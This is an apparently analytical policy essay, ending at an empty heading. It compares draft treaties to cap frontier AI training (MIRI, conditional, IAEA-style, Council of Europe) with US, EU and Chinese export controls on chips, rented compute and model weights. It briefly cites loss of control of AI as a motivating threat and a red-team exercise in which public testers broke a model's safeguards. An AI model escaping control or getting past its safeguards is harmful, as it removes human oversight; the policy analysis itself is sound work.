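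Two other gaps matter for feasibility. The draft has no article on ratification or entry into force, so negotiators would have to settle whose consent starts the 120-day clock. It also controls the training of models much more tightly than their use. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought it was not obvious that running existing models could speed up the creation of superintelligence. They warned that once models could do much of AI research, a treaty would have to police how models were used, which is more invasive. Models have become far more capable since then, so a treaty negotiated now would probably need those stricter controls on use.

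Scher and colleagues also sketch a gradual route, which they present as one possible path rather than a recommendation. The United States and China would begin with a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Later they would exchange confidential reports on their most important systems and notify each other of large training runs. Binding limits would come only after that. This gradual approach looks much more like the history of arms control than signing a single comprehensive treaty would.

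### What other proposals have in common

MIRI's draft is one of the strictest of several proposals. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed proposals published since 2023 by researchers and campaigners. Most would regulate models above a compute threshold and revise the threshold as algorithms improve. Developers of models above the threshold would typically have to submit them to tests, protect them against theft and show that the developers manage risks competently.

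The thresholds differ by a factor of 10,000. The table gives them in FLOP for the MIRI draft and four proposals from the review: those of Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, Tolga Bilge, a group led by Robert Trager, and the campaign group PauseAI.

| Proposal | Regulation begins | Only a joint international laboratory may train | Nobody may train |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil | 10^21 | 10^24 | – |
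| MIRI draft | 10^22 | – | 10^24 |
| Bilge | 10^23 | 10^23 | 2.5 × 10^25 |
| Trager's group | 10^24 | – | – |
| PauseAI | 10^25 | – | – |

The figures differ partly because the proposals have different purposes. Trager's group wants an international body to certify that each country regulates AI properly, while Miotti and Wasil want to keep the most powerful systems out of private hands. A joint laboratory would let some frontier research continue and might attract scientists who would otherwise oppose a treaty, but it would also build the systems that MIRI wants nobody to build yet.

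Researchers also disagree about the legal form. Matthijs Maas and José Jaime Villalobos favour a framework convention, in which states first agree on general aims and institutions and add detailed protocols later, as they did for climate change. Others think no treaty is achievable for now and would rather strengthen existing bodies, technical standards and voluntary codes. So even many people who want more international regulation think a comprehensive treaty is infeasible, and they usually propose soft law rather than export controls.

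### A pause that waits for a finding

Scholefield and colleagues also proposed the Conditional AI Safety Treaty. Its pause would begin only once AI safety institutes (the government bodies that test advanced models) found an unacceptable risk, but much of the treaty would apply from the start. Developers of models above a compute threshold would have to give government evaluators access during training, and accredited auditors would check the developers' security and management. Cloud companies would have to identify their customers and report how much compute each one uses.

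The conditional treaty requires much less of a government at signing than MIRI's draft does. A state that doubts the danger gives up some secrecy but no capability, and it can expect that the pause will never happen. Scholefield and colleagues would let the safety institutes set the threshold. Their treaty would cover both military and civilian models, and they regard American and Chinese membership as essential.

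But the proposal only postpones the hardest decision. Somebody would have to declare a leading company's model too dangerous, probably when the model was at its most valuable, and the company's own government would have to stop it. The proposal has no rule for resolving disagreements between the American and Chinese institutes.

The tests may not support such a decision either. Britain's institute has said that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. Luca Righetti, whose argument Scholefield and colleagues discuss, says that a model that can answer questions about biology is not necessarily dangerous, though one that cannot is probably no help with a bioweapon. Righetti suggests designing tests that would persuade policymakers, such as a controlled trial of whether people without training could make a weapon with the model's help. Miotti and Wasil would instead require developers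 to show that a model is safe, though they acknowledge that nobody can yet do this fully.

The treaty's practical effect would depend largely on who bears the burden of proof. If tests are weak, the pause never happens when regulators must prove danger, but begins at once when developers must prove safety. In the second case, the conditional treaty becomes much like MIRI's.

### An agency that permits frontier AI

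Belfield proposes an International AI Agency, modelled on the IAEA, that would help countries develop frontier AI safely. It would write common safety standards, check that companies and data centers follow them, and spread the benefits of AI through research and access to computing. Spreading the benefits follows the IAEA's double mandate to promote nuclear energy and guard against its military use. It would give poorer countries a reason to join even if they thought the risks were exaggerated.

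The agency would grow out of national regulation. Safety institutes would test new models and compare methods, and governments would agree on standards at the international AI summits. The agency would then begin remote monitoring and, later, trial inspections of data centers. Belfield notes that the IAEA also started small, applying safeguards only to research reactors and small power reactors. A separate agreement would deny advanced chips to countries that did not meet the agency's standards.

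Belfield starts from a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times MIRI's cap, and expects it to rise, so that only the largest companies would ever deal with the agency. That makes the plan cheaper and easier to accept. But the plan does little to reassure anyone who thinks the next generation of models could escape control, because the agency is meant to make large training runs acceptable, not to prevent them.

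Critics of an IAEA for AI have objected that governments agreed about nuclear risks in 1957 but do not agree about AI, and that software is intangible. Belfield replies that testing will provide evidence about the risks, and that training, unlike the finished model, depends on huge and visible machinery. The second reply is stronger, because evidence from tests persuades only governments that trust the testers. Belfield wrote in September 2024, when a US executive order still required developers to report their largest training runs. That order has since been revoked, which removes an important part of the national regulation on which the agency was to rest. Belfield also accepts that the case for the agency would be much weaker if developers could make large advances without ever larger data centers.

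### The binding treaty that limits no training run

The Council of Europe's AI convention, the only binding AI treaty that governments have adopted, has almost nothing in common with these plans. Its parties must assess AI's effects on human rights, let people complain, and consider whether to ban uses they judge incompatible with those rights.

These duties apply in full to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other private companies, a party must declare whether it will apply the convention's own obligations or take "other appropriate measures". This flexibility makes it easier for countries with different legal traditions to join, but two parties may treat the same AI developer quite differently.

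Most of the convention does not apply to a large training run, because it excludes research, national security and defence. The research exclusion covers systems not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Activities exempted on security grounds must still respect international law. The convention also has no compute threshold, register of chips or international inspectorate.

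A treaty can be legally binding and still demand little. A country could comply fully with the convention while its companies trained models of any size. By late October 2026, the convention had only one ratification and was not yet in force. It is a poor test of whether states would accept limits on frontier AI, because they were not asked to accept any. It does show that even a modest treaty, negotiated mostly among friendly governments, takes many years to become law.

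### How a limit would end

A cap on AI development needs a way to end, unless its supporters mean it to be permanent. MIRI's draft has unlimited duration. In their commentary, but not in the draft's fifteen articles, Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for lifting the restrictions, including a research field with a record of solving safety problems over several years, expert consensus that its methods work, and a single, internationally monitored project to build advanced AI.

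Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, takes up this neglected part of the problem. Finke imagines that the NATO countries and China have capped training compute and must decide when to raise the cap. A good condition for doing so would satisfy four criteria:

- **Accuracy:** it is met when the risks have really fallen, even though companies will try to satisfy it on paper.
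- **Preservation of sovereignty:** a state that changes its mind has a plausible way out.
- **Verifiability:** everyone can tell whether it has been met.
- **Precedent:** something similar has worked in an earlier treaty.

The order is Finke's and assumes that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s. If they feared AI less, they would care more about sovereignty and clear rules.

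No condition does well on all four. A fixed expiry date is clear but unrelated to the danger, and companies could use the wait to prepare to race. Progress in safety research is the most accurate condition but is difficult to measure. In a test Finke describes, an AI company paid people to break a model's safeguards. Nobody got past all of them in about 3,000 hours of attempts, but when the company opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. A condition based on the first result would have lifted the cap too early. The condition could instead be an absence of accidents, but someone who wanted to keep the cap could cause one deliberately.

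Earlier treaties offer little guidance on when an AI treaty should end. Finke examined eight, counting the ozone convention and its protocol as one, and found none that set out conditions for ending once it had achieved its purpose. Their exit provisions mostly deal with states that want to leave early.

| Treaty | Duration | Notice to withdraw | Withdrawals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | At least 14 years | 2 years | Japan, which ended it for everyone |
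| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | 25 years, later made indefinite | 3 months | North Korea (disputed) |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | Unlimited | 6 months | United States |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Unlimited | 3 months | None |
| Vienna Convention and Montreal Protocol on ozone (1985, 1987) | No end date | 1 year, after the first 4 years | None |
| START, on strategic nuclear arms (1991) | 15 years, extendable by 5 | 6 months | None |
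| Paris Agreement on climate (2015) | No end date | 1 year, after the first 3 years | United States, twice |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (2017) | Unlimited | 12 months | None |

(Finke gives six months for the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but its Article X requires three.)

Finke recommends a five-year agreement. During that time a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing the cap, and the parties would have to approve them. If they could not agree, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. This borrows from the ozone treaties, in which states committed first to research and two years later to specific cuts. Unlike in those treaties, the restrictions would apply from the beginning.

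MIRI's draft keeps the cap in place until both Washington and Beijing agree to loosen it, while Finke's seems to let it lapse unless the parties agree to keep it. Under Finke's plan, a government that wanted to resume the race would only have to wait five years and then refuse to renew the cap. That easier exit also makes the plan easier to sign.

They differ just as sharply on withdrawal. Finke would allow a party to leave on four months' notice if extraordinary events required it, such as a country outside the agreement acquiring enough chips to train a model at the limit and starting to build a data center for them. Members would need to be free of the cap before the data center was ready, and the fastest construction of a frontier data center so far took about four months. This notice period is fairly short by historical standards. Of 86 international agreements in an earlier study, roughly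 28% had one as short or shorter. If no outsider had a realistic chance of catching up, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause.

This reasoning holds only if the cap is loose. Finke assumes a limit near the scale of a current frontier training run, which requires an enormous new building. Under MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP, an outsider could finish a run at the limit in four months with about 100 H100s, using the same chip speed assumptions as before. Some university departments own that many. The notice could not be based on construction time because nothing would need to be built, so members would have to rely on keeping chips away from outsiders.

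Scher and colleagues would require a state to give twelve months' notice before withdrawing, because they worry about what it might do after it leaves. During that year, the state would have to hand over its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment or make them permanently unusable. Other countries could still act against it after it left if it tried to build superintelligence. A small country might comply, but it is hard to picture the United States or China deciding that its supreme interests were at stake and then spending a year dismantling its own AI industry.

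## How export controls apply to chips, rented computing and AI models

Export controls need no new international agreement, but a government can apply them only to what its law defines as an export of a controlled item. Shipping AI chips abroad clearly qualifies. An AI model is a set of files, which the developer may give to one customer, post online for everyone, or keep on its own servers while people abroad use it remotely. The law treats these three cases very differently, for reasons that have little to do with how dangerous the model is.

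### The legal tests

Much of the export control vocabulary comes from the Wassenaar Arrangement and predates modern AI. Kolja Brockmann of SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, applied it to AI in *When do export controls apply to artificial intelligence (AI) algorithms, training data and models?* (2026).

An exporter first looks for the item on a control list. List entries describe items by technical parameters, such as a chip's speed or a machine tool's precision, so checking hardware mostly means reading its data sheet. Dual-use entries also have subcategories for related software and technology, while Wassenaar's list of military goods has separate entries for software and technology.

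An AI model can count as software under export controls. Even if no entry on a control list describes it, it may need a licence if it was "specially designed or modified" for the development, production or use of a controlled item. A program written to steer a listed missile would meet this test. States differ in how strictly they interpret the phrase, so the same model could need a licence in one country but not in another.

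A model might also count as technology, which Wassenaar defines as specific information necessary for the development, production or use of a product. The definition gives blueprints, formulae and "models" as examples. Its drafters presumably meant engineering models, but Brockmann thinks the wording could conceivably cover algorithms, training data and trained AI models. Technology needs a licence only if it is "required" for a controlled item to reach the performance that put the item on the list. This test excludes much useful information, such as an aerodynamics textbook, which helps missile engineers but isn't what gives any particular missile its range. It could cover wind-tunnel data on a particular missile's fins.

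A catch-all control may still apply to an unlisted item. The multilateral standard covers items going to nuclear, chemical or biological weapons programmes, or to a military use in a country under a United Nations arms embargo. China is under no such embargo, so the standard does not oblige governments to require a licence for exporting an unlisted model to a Chinese arms manufacturer. Governments can set stricter rules in their own law. In the United States, even an unlisted item of American origin remains subject to rules about who will use it and for what (Cremean, 2025, *AI Export Controls*).

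Controls on technology generally do not cover basic scientific research, which Wassenaar defines as work done mainly to learn about fundamental principles rather than to reach a practical goal. A company's unpublished method for training a better commercial model would not easily meet that definition. The controls also exempt software and technology "in the public domain", meaning that anyone may pass it on. Software on general retail sale is usually exempt too.

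Brockmann suggests that AI exporters look for signs of a system's purpose at each stage of its development. A basic learning algorithm has so many applications that it would rarely be "required" for a controlled item, even if the finished model were. Raw data also has no specific purpose, but selecting and labelling it usually gives it one. If a company labels 200,000 aerial photographs of armoured vehicles for a drone's targeting system, the labels show what the data is for, and a licensing officer could reasonably treat the resulting model as specially designed. Arms manufacturers often prepare or commission their own data, which makes such cases easier to judge.

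The method works much less well for the models that worry people most. A large general-purpose model might help someone design a pathogen, but nobody designed it for that, and its developer may not know which customer will try. The tests depend on what a model was designed for or what the exporter knows about its use, not on what the model can do. Brockmann accepts that controls cannot cover every transfer of widely applicable models without seriously disrupting AI development and trade.

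The table applies the tests to four transfers under US law as it stood in early December 2026.

| Transfer | Does a list entry cover it? | Other grounds for a licence | Exemption | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 H100 chips shipped to China | Yes | None needed | None | Licence required |
| Foreign cluster rented to a Chinese firm | The chips, but not the rental | Data-center end-use control | Commercial recommender systems | Licence required above a size limit |
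| Closed weights of a general-purpose model sent privately to a Chinese company | Not since November 2026 | Weapons-related use, or a restricted recipient | Rarely | Usually no licence |
| Open weights posted online | No | Usually none | Published material | No licence |

### A shipment of chips

Suppose an American company sells 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips to a buyer in Shanghai. Entry 3A090 of the US Commerce Control List covers data-center chips according to their total processing performance (TPP). This is the chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers:

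989 × 16 ≈ 15,800 TPP.

The H100 is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, and its TPP is the same. That TPP is far above the entry's main threshold of 4,800, so the H100 is a listed item. The exporter does not need to consider special design or required technology, and cannot use the exemptions for research and published material because they do not apply to hardware.

The chips were probably made in Taiwan, but US export controls can still cover them. Under its foreign direct product rule, the United States claims authority over certain foreign-made goods that come directly from American technology, software or equipment. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to the newest US rule, notes that the new rule keeps this claim worldwide for advanced chips.

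A sale to China therefore needs a licence, and whether the company would get one depends on the chip. Since January 2026, officials have considered applications for chips below 21,000 TPP case by case, under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). These chips include the H200, a version of the H100 with more memory. The exporter must certify, among other things, that there are enough of the chips for American customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test their performance.

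US chip controls depend on where a buyer is headquartered as well as where the chips are going, because a Chinese company can build a data center anywhere. Since November 2023 the United States has required a licence for advanced chips going to any company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Greenberg Traurig (2026), another law firm, reports that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restated this headquarters test on 31 May 2026, after confusion about which rules it was still enforcing. In January BIS had kept its presumption of denial for Chinese-headquartered companies located outside China, so on paper a Chinese company has a better chance of receiving H200s inside China than outside it.

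Most of the difficulty with chip shipments is in establishing facts, such as who really owns the buyer and where the chips will go next. A legal question arises when a foreign company designs its own chip and pays a factory to make it, since the factory may not know what the chip is for. BIS tells factories to presume that certain advanced chips are data-center AI chips unless there is adequate evidence otherwise. In November 2026 it reduced the ways to rebut that presumption when the designer is in a country that needs a licence for such chips.

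### A rented cluster

Suppose that a Malaysian company lawfully buys the same 1,000 chips, installs them near Kuala Lumpur and rents them to a Chinese AI developer. The developer uploads its code and data and downloads a trained model. It has received no hardware, and perhaps no American software or technology either.

For years this was enough to put the rental outside US export law. BIS advised in January 2009, and again in 2014, that its regulations did not cover providing computing capacity through the cloud, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). There were exceptions, and in May 2025 BIS warned that a licence might be necessary if a supplier knew someone would use advanced chips to train a model for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The warning was the main point of a policy statement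 on when other controls might apply to such chips, which the law firm Miller & Chevalier listed in its summary from that time. The statement accompanied BIS's announcement that it would stop enforcing a set of AI rules inherited from the Biden administration (Miller & Chevalier, 2026).

Ordinary commercial rental of computing remained lawful and became a large business. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) described investments of more than $21 billion by big cloud companies in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, and said Chinese customers had reserved much of the capacity for five to seven years. It also counted at least eleven state-linked Chinese organisations that had sought restricted American technology through cloud services in other countries. Carnegie called the rentals "perfectly legal", even when the data center was in the United States.

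The law changed on 19 November 2026, when *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), took effect. The rule uses the term "Super Intelligence", or SI, in place of "artificial intelligence" because an executive order has directed agencies to do so. The agency's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with writing the rule. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen BIS issue a rule that it had not written.

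The rule adds an end-use control to the chips rather than declaring that renting out computing power is an export. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data center, wherever it is, if the supplier has "knowledge" that the data center will give a "significant" amount of computing power to a company that meets the headquarters test. In US export law, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, so a supplier cannot avoid the requirement by not asking obvious questions. Officials will consider applications case by case, so the rule does not ban these exports.

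The rule also covers changes of use after delivery, so it can apply to the Malaysian company, whose chips have already arrived. If a data center starts renting a significant amount of computing to customers headquartered in China, its owner or operator needs a licence, even if it bought the chips from somebody else. Morrison Foerster points out that the usual allowance for foreign products with only a little American content does not apply. So an operator can't avoid the control by building American chips into a foreign-made server.

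Data centers that were serving such customers before the rule have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that continue without one will "face future export restrictions". This penalty is unusual because a company that breaks an ordinary licence requirement risks a fine or prosecution, whereas here BIS mainly threatens to restrict later shipments. BIS may doubt that it can punish a service that its own advice had allowed. Morrison Foerster call some of the rule's assertions about earlier deployments significant but contestable.

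It is also unclear whether the control covers data centers inside the United States. The control applies to exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country, and BIS describes its target as overseas data centers. Shipping a chip from an American warehouse to a data center in Virginia is none of these. The phrase "wherever located" suggests a wider reach, but it is hard to see what transaction BIS would license if a Chinese company rented that data center's chips.

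Computing for "commercial recommender systems" needs no licence. Online shops and social media companies, for example, use these systems to choose what to show people, and BIS considers them less of a threat to national security. But a recommender can run on the same chips as a language model, so to rely on the exemption, a data center has to know what its customer is computing as well as who the customer is.

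The rule also now requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS considers the risk of diversion higher than normal. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries. Companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt if the exporter files reports, which Stan says are monthly. Microsoft could equip a data center in Malaysia without this licence, while a Malaysian rival would need one for the same chips. The exemption does not cover the data-center control, so Microsoft would still have to watch how much computing it rented to Chinese customers.

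The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026), written before the rule, describes limits on remote access as a move from blocking individual shipments to managing how companies accumulate and use computing power over time. That brings export controls closer to what a treaty would do. Licensing officers used to need to know where a chip was going, but now private operators, instead of international inspectors, must keep track of its customers for as long as it runs.

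### What 12 million TPP allows

The word "significant" has a number attached. Section 744.24 of the regulations, as Morrison Foerster and Wiley Rein both report, sets the limit at 12 million aggregate TPP, which is the TPP of all the relevant chips added together. For H100s this is

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips.

At the 2025 price of roughly $31,000 each, the chips would cost about $24 million. Nvidia's newer B200 has about 36,000 TPP, so a customer could rent only about 330 of them before reaching the same total processing power.

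To see what a renter could train, divide the cap by the bit length. With 16-bit numbers, 12 million TPP is 750,000 trillion operations a second, or 7.5 × 10^17. Assume that the chips achieve 40% of their peak:

0.4 × 7.5 × 10^17 = 3 × 10^17 operations a second.

| Size of training run | Comparison | Time at the cap |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | MIRI draft treaty's ban | 39 days |
| 3 × 10^24 FLOP | DeepSeek-V3 | Just under 4 months |
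| 10^25 FLOP | Extra duties under the EU's AI Act | About a year |
| 2 × 10^25 FLOP | GPT-4 | About 2 years |
| 10^26 FLOP | Belfield's proposed agency | Over 10 years |

Training with 8-bit numbers, which some developers do, would halve these times.

A Chinese developer can therefore rent enough computing to pass the 10^24 FLOP limit in MIRI's draft treaty in under six weeks, without anyone needing a licence under the data-center control. The draft would also require registration of any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, and the American cap is 47 times that threshold. On the same assumptions, BIS would have to lower the cap to about 1.3 million TPP, or 80 H100s, to keep a renter from reaching 10^24 FLOP within a year.

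The two limits have different purposes, so it would be unfair to call this a failure. MIRI wants to stop anyone from training a model above a fixed size, however slowly. BIS wants to deny companies from countries of concern the computing they would need to train and run advanced models. A limit on speed makes sense for that purpose, because a model that takes two years to train is old by the time it is finished, and a developer that can use only 760 H100s at once is far behind competitors with hundreds of thousands.

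But a limit on speed restricts how much computing a customer can use at one time, not in total. Like the thresholds in MIRI's draft, the limit would have to keep falling as training methods improve. It also doesn't cover computing that Chinese companies own in China.

The rule counts computing across "linked data centers", meaning facilities that are networked to share resources and balance work as one system. Without this, a developer could avoid the control by renting 700 chips in each of ten buildings and connecting them. Ten unconnected clusters still seem to fall outside the control, and a developer could use them to train ten smaller models or run copies of a finished one. Morrison Foerster advises companies to comment on both the threshold and the method of adding up computing. The public can comment until 19 January 2027, and BIS may revise the rule afterwards.

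### Closed weights sent privately

In the third transfer, an American developer sends the weights of its best model to a company in Shanghai under a confidential contract. For many dangers, this is more serious than sending a few hundred chips, because the company could use the model without the developer's supervision.

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 created a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips and, as Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) explains, new controls on closed model weights. The controls on weights, under list entry 4E091, covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and in November 2026 it rescinded most of it, including 4E091 and the worldwide licence requirement for chips. Licence requirements for specific countries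 and users remained.

Without 4E091, the developer must apply the general tests. The model is not specially designed for a controlled item if its purpose is to answer questions and write code. Its weights are not obviously "required" for any listed product. Unless the developer knows of a weapons-related use, or the recipient is on a restricted list, the transfer appears to need no licence. The United States therefore usually requires no licence to export a model trained on tens of thousands of H100s, although it requires one to send a single H100 to Shanghai.

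Commercial interest partly fills the gap, since a developer that has spent billions of dollars on a model has a strong reason to keep the weights to itself. But that protection is not a legal requirement, and it would disappear if the company decided to sell the weights.

The result would be different for a specialised model. If the developer had trained it on confidential data to improve a listed missile's guidance, the model could qualify as specially designed software or required technology. A catch-all control could apply if the Shanghai company said it wanted the model for chemical weapons. The law is clear at these extremes, but two licensing authorities could reasonably disagree about a general-purpose model that its developer has tuned slightly for, say, planning military supplies.

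The law also barely covers access without a transfer. According to Wiley Rein, BIS has traditionally held that a company does not export software by hosting it on an American server for foreigners to use, provided they cannot download it or receive any code. A Chinese company that sends questions to a model through a programming interface gets the model's answers but not its weights. The new rule narrows BIS's position on remote access for large-scale computing but does not overturn it.

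The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets BIS control emerging technologies through lists and catch-all rules, but requires officials to consider whether foreigners are developing the same technology, how controls would affect American development, and whether the controls would work. Cremean argues that BIS has imposed few software controls because many would be ineffective. Those it has imposed have been narrow. One entry from 2020 covered only software with particular features for training neural networks to analyse satellite images. Cremean's argument is persuasive for widely taught algorithms, but weaker for the handful of closed models that foreign developers cannot match, which 4E091 was meant to cover.

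### Weights posted online

If the same developer instead publishes the weights for anyone to download, they are in the public domain and the controls do not apply. American regulations mostly exclude published software and technology from their scope, so the catch-all controls do not apply to them either. Even the Diffusion Rule did not restrict open weights.

An exporter can therefore need a licence to send a specialised model to one foreign laboratory but not to publish it for everyone. The exemption for published material protects scientific publication and avoids pointless controls on files that thousands of people already have. It made sense for textbooks and journal articles, which usually give readers knowledge but leave them most of the work, whereas model weights are closer to a finished product.

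Some developers publish weights with conditions, such as a ban on certain uses or on very large companies. Wassenaar's definition requires that there be no restrictions on passing the material on, apart from copyright, and it is open to argument whether a use restriction defeats the exemption. A developer that first shares its weights with fifty selected partners has not published them, so the ordinary tests apply until the general release.

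To control open weights, a government would have to act before publication, with a rule that treats the first release as an export. In the United States, such a rule would probably face a constitutional challenge on free speech grounds.

### The European Union's dual-use regulation

The EU applies nearly the same tests through Regulation 2021/821, which binds all member states, although national authorities issue the licences. Annex I combines the control lists of the supplier regimes. The definition of an export expressly includes sending software or technology electronically to people outside the EU and making it available to them online. A French developer that puts closed weights on a server for a customer in Brazil is therefore exporting them, but it needs a licence only if the model is listed in Annex I or a catch-all applies. The definition does not mention renting out computing power.

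The EU's catch-all controls are in some ways broader than the multilateral standard. They cover weapons of mass destruction and military uses in countries under an arms embargo, and Article 5 adds unlisted cyber-surveillance items that may be intended for internal repression or serious violations of human rights. An AI model that sorts intercepted messages to find dissidents could qualify. Facial recognition on public cameras is less clearly covered, because the article applies only to items specially designed for covert surveillance through information and telecommunication systems. Brockmann suggests adding specific list entries for sensitive technologies of this kind.

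Member states can also control unlisted items on their own for reasons of public security or human rights, and other members may then rely on the first state's list. A single government could use this power to control model weights without waiting for the EU or the Wassenaar Arrangement to act. It would have to define which weights the control covered, and developers could move to another member state, since most dual-use items travel freely within the EU.

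As a more modest first step, Brockmann would have governments publish guidance on what "required" and "specially designed" mean for AI. They could also name uses that should trigger a control, such as fully autonomous weapons. These steps would make the present system more predictable, particularly for researchers who do not realise that they are exporters, but would not bring a general-purpose model under control merely because it is powerful.

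### China's draft list

China has proposed controls that apply much more directly to AI technology. On 16 October 2026 it published a draft list of 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) and computing clusters, as AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026). The commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse.

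The draft would cover companies that deploy restricted models overseas. A Chinese developer would need permission to install such a model's weights in a customer's data center in Dubai, but not to let the same customer use the model through a website, an app or a programming interface. The United States makes much the same distinction.

The United States has just removed its only control-list entry for the weights of general-purpose models, while China is proposing to license the export of some models. China's draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers, and offers simplified licensing for open-source exports. Simplified licensing would be unnecessary if every open-source release were exempt, so a developer may need a licence before it publishes a restricted model for the first time. American and European law have no such control on publication.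 The requirement would matter because Chinese companies make the best open-weight models.

How strict it would be depends on which models the final list restricts and how readily officials grant the simplified licences. The draft already has some effect, because companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until the final version comes into force, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (October 2026).

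## Which dangers each instrument can reach

The table compares American export controls, as of early December 2026, with a specific draft treaty, the MIRI text by Scher and colleagues. Export controls would always look weak beside treaties in general, because a treaty can cover anything its parties agree to include.

| Case | US export controls | MIRI's draft treaty |
|---|---|---|
| A laboratory in an exporting state trains a dangerous system at home | No limit on the training | Ban above 10^24 FLOP |
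| A firm publishes capable open weights | Exempt as published material | Limits on training new models, but no recall of old ones |
| A criminal group uses a model over the internet | Usually not an export | Few limits on using existing models |
| An army gives AI control of its weapons | No limit on a state's own forces | No limit if the model is small or already exists |
| A small training run succeeds through better algorithms | Published research is exempt | Limits on research, which are hard to enforce |
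| A state trains on chips it makes itself | Limits on chipmaking machines only | Full limits for members, none that bind outsiders |

The treaty also has gaps in most of these cases. It does clearly better than export controls in the first case, and much of the debate over those controls is about how much that case matters.

### The exporter's own laboratories

The main argument against relying on export controls has three premises and a conclusion:

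1. The gravest risks come from developing the most advanced systems.
2. Most of that development happens in states that apply export controls.
3. Those controls govern transfers to foreigners, not work at home.
4. So export controls cannot limit the gravest risks.

The second premise is well supported. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites estimates that the United States has roughly three-quarters of the world's AI computing performance and China about 15%. Both governments control exports.

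The third premise needs a qualification, because export controls can affect a laboratory inside the United States if it has foreign staff. American law treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign national in the country as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department went further and ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, even an Anthropic employee in the United States, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. Two weeks later the department exempted Anthropic's foreign employees and some trusted partners from the rule on Mythos 5, and on 30 June it withdrew the order, according to Digital Policy Alert's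 *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*.

An export control kept Americans from using an American model for over two weeks. But the order did not limit what Anthropic could train, and a laboratory staffed entirely by citizens and permanent residents could have kept developing new systems.

People disagree most about the first premise. Scher and colleagues think that humanity would probably survive even catastrophic misuse of AI, but that a system that escaped control could cause extinction. By contrast, the primary concern of Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), in *Our position on open-weights models* is that authoritarian governments will build more powerful models than the United States has and use them for permanent military superiority or for repression. Chip controls directly address that danger because they slow laboratories abroad.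 The conclusion should therefore be the narrower one that a state's export controls can slow development abroad but not at home.

### What a lead is worth

Defenders of export controls reply that slowing foreign laboratories makes everyone safer. For one thing, it reduces the number of competitors. Suppose six laboratories could build a dangerous system, and each has an independent 5% chance of causing a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is

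1 − 0.95^6 ≈ 26%.

If export controls keep three of the laboratories out, the chance falls to about 14% without any rival government having to agree. But if the other three become less careful and each runs a 10% risk, the total returns to 27%. It is unclear whether they would become more or less careful. A laboratory with fewer rivals has less reason to hurry, but a government that has worked to win a lead may want to use it.

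Controls might also give companies more time for safety work. Suppose a company needs nine months to make a new system safe, and its nearest Chinese rival is six months behind. If the company waits, the rival overtakes it. Controls that widened the gap to twelve months would let the company wait without being overtaken, but would not require it to wait. It might spend the extra months building the next system instead. If another American company were only one month behind, competition might leave it little choice, however far behind China was.

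So companies are likely to use the extra time for safety only if something at home makes them. A July 2026 Lawfare article disputes two assumptions behind American policy: that denying the best models to rivals keeps the United States ahead, and that the country cannot risk regulating AI because China will not. The second assumption weakens the case for gaining time more than the first, because a government that accepts it will never require companies to slow down, however long their lead.

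Some members of Congress evidently reject that assumption. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals, the SAFE AI, MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts, under which a new regulator in the Commerce Department would evaluate advanced models and the government could block dangerous ones. MONITOR would require approval before a developer released an advanced model. The White House has also given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. With laws like these, the United States could restrain its own companies without a treaty and combine those limits with export controls. But it still could not control how a Chinese laboratory worked, only slow its supply of chips.

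### A harm that crossed a border without an export

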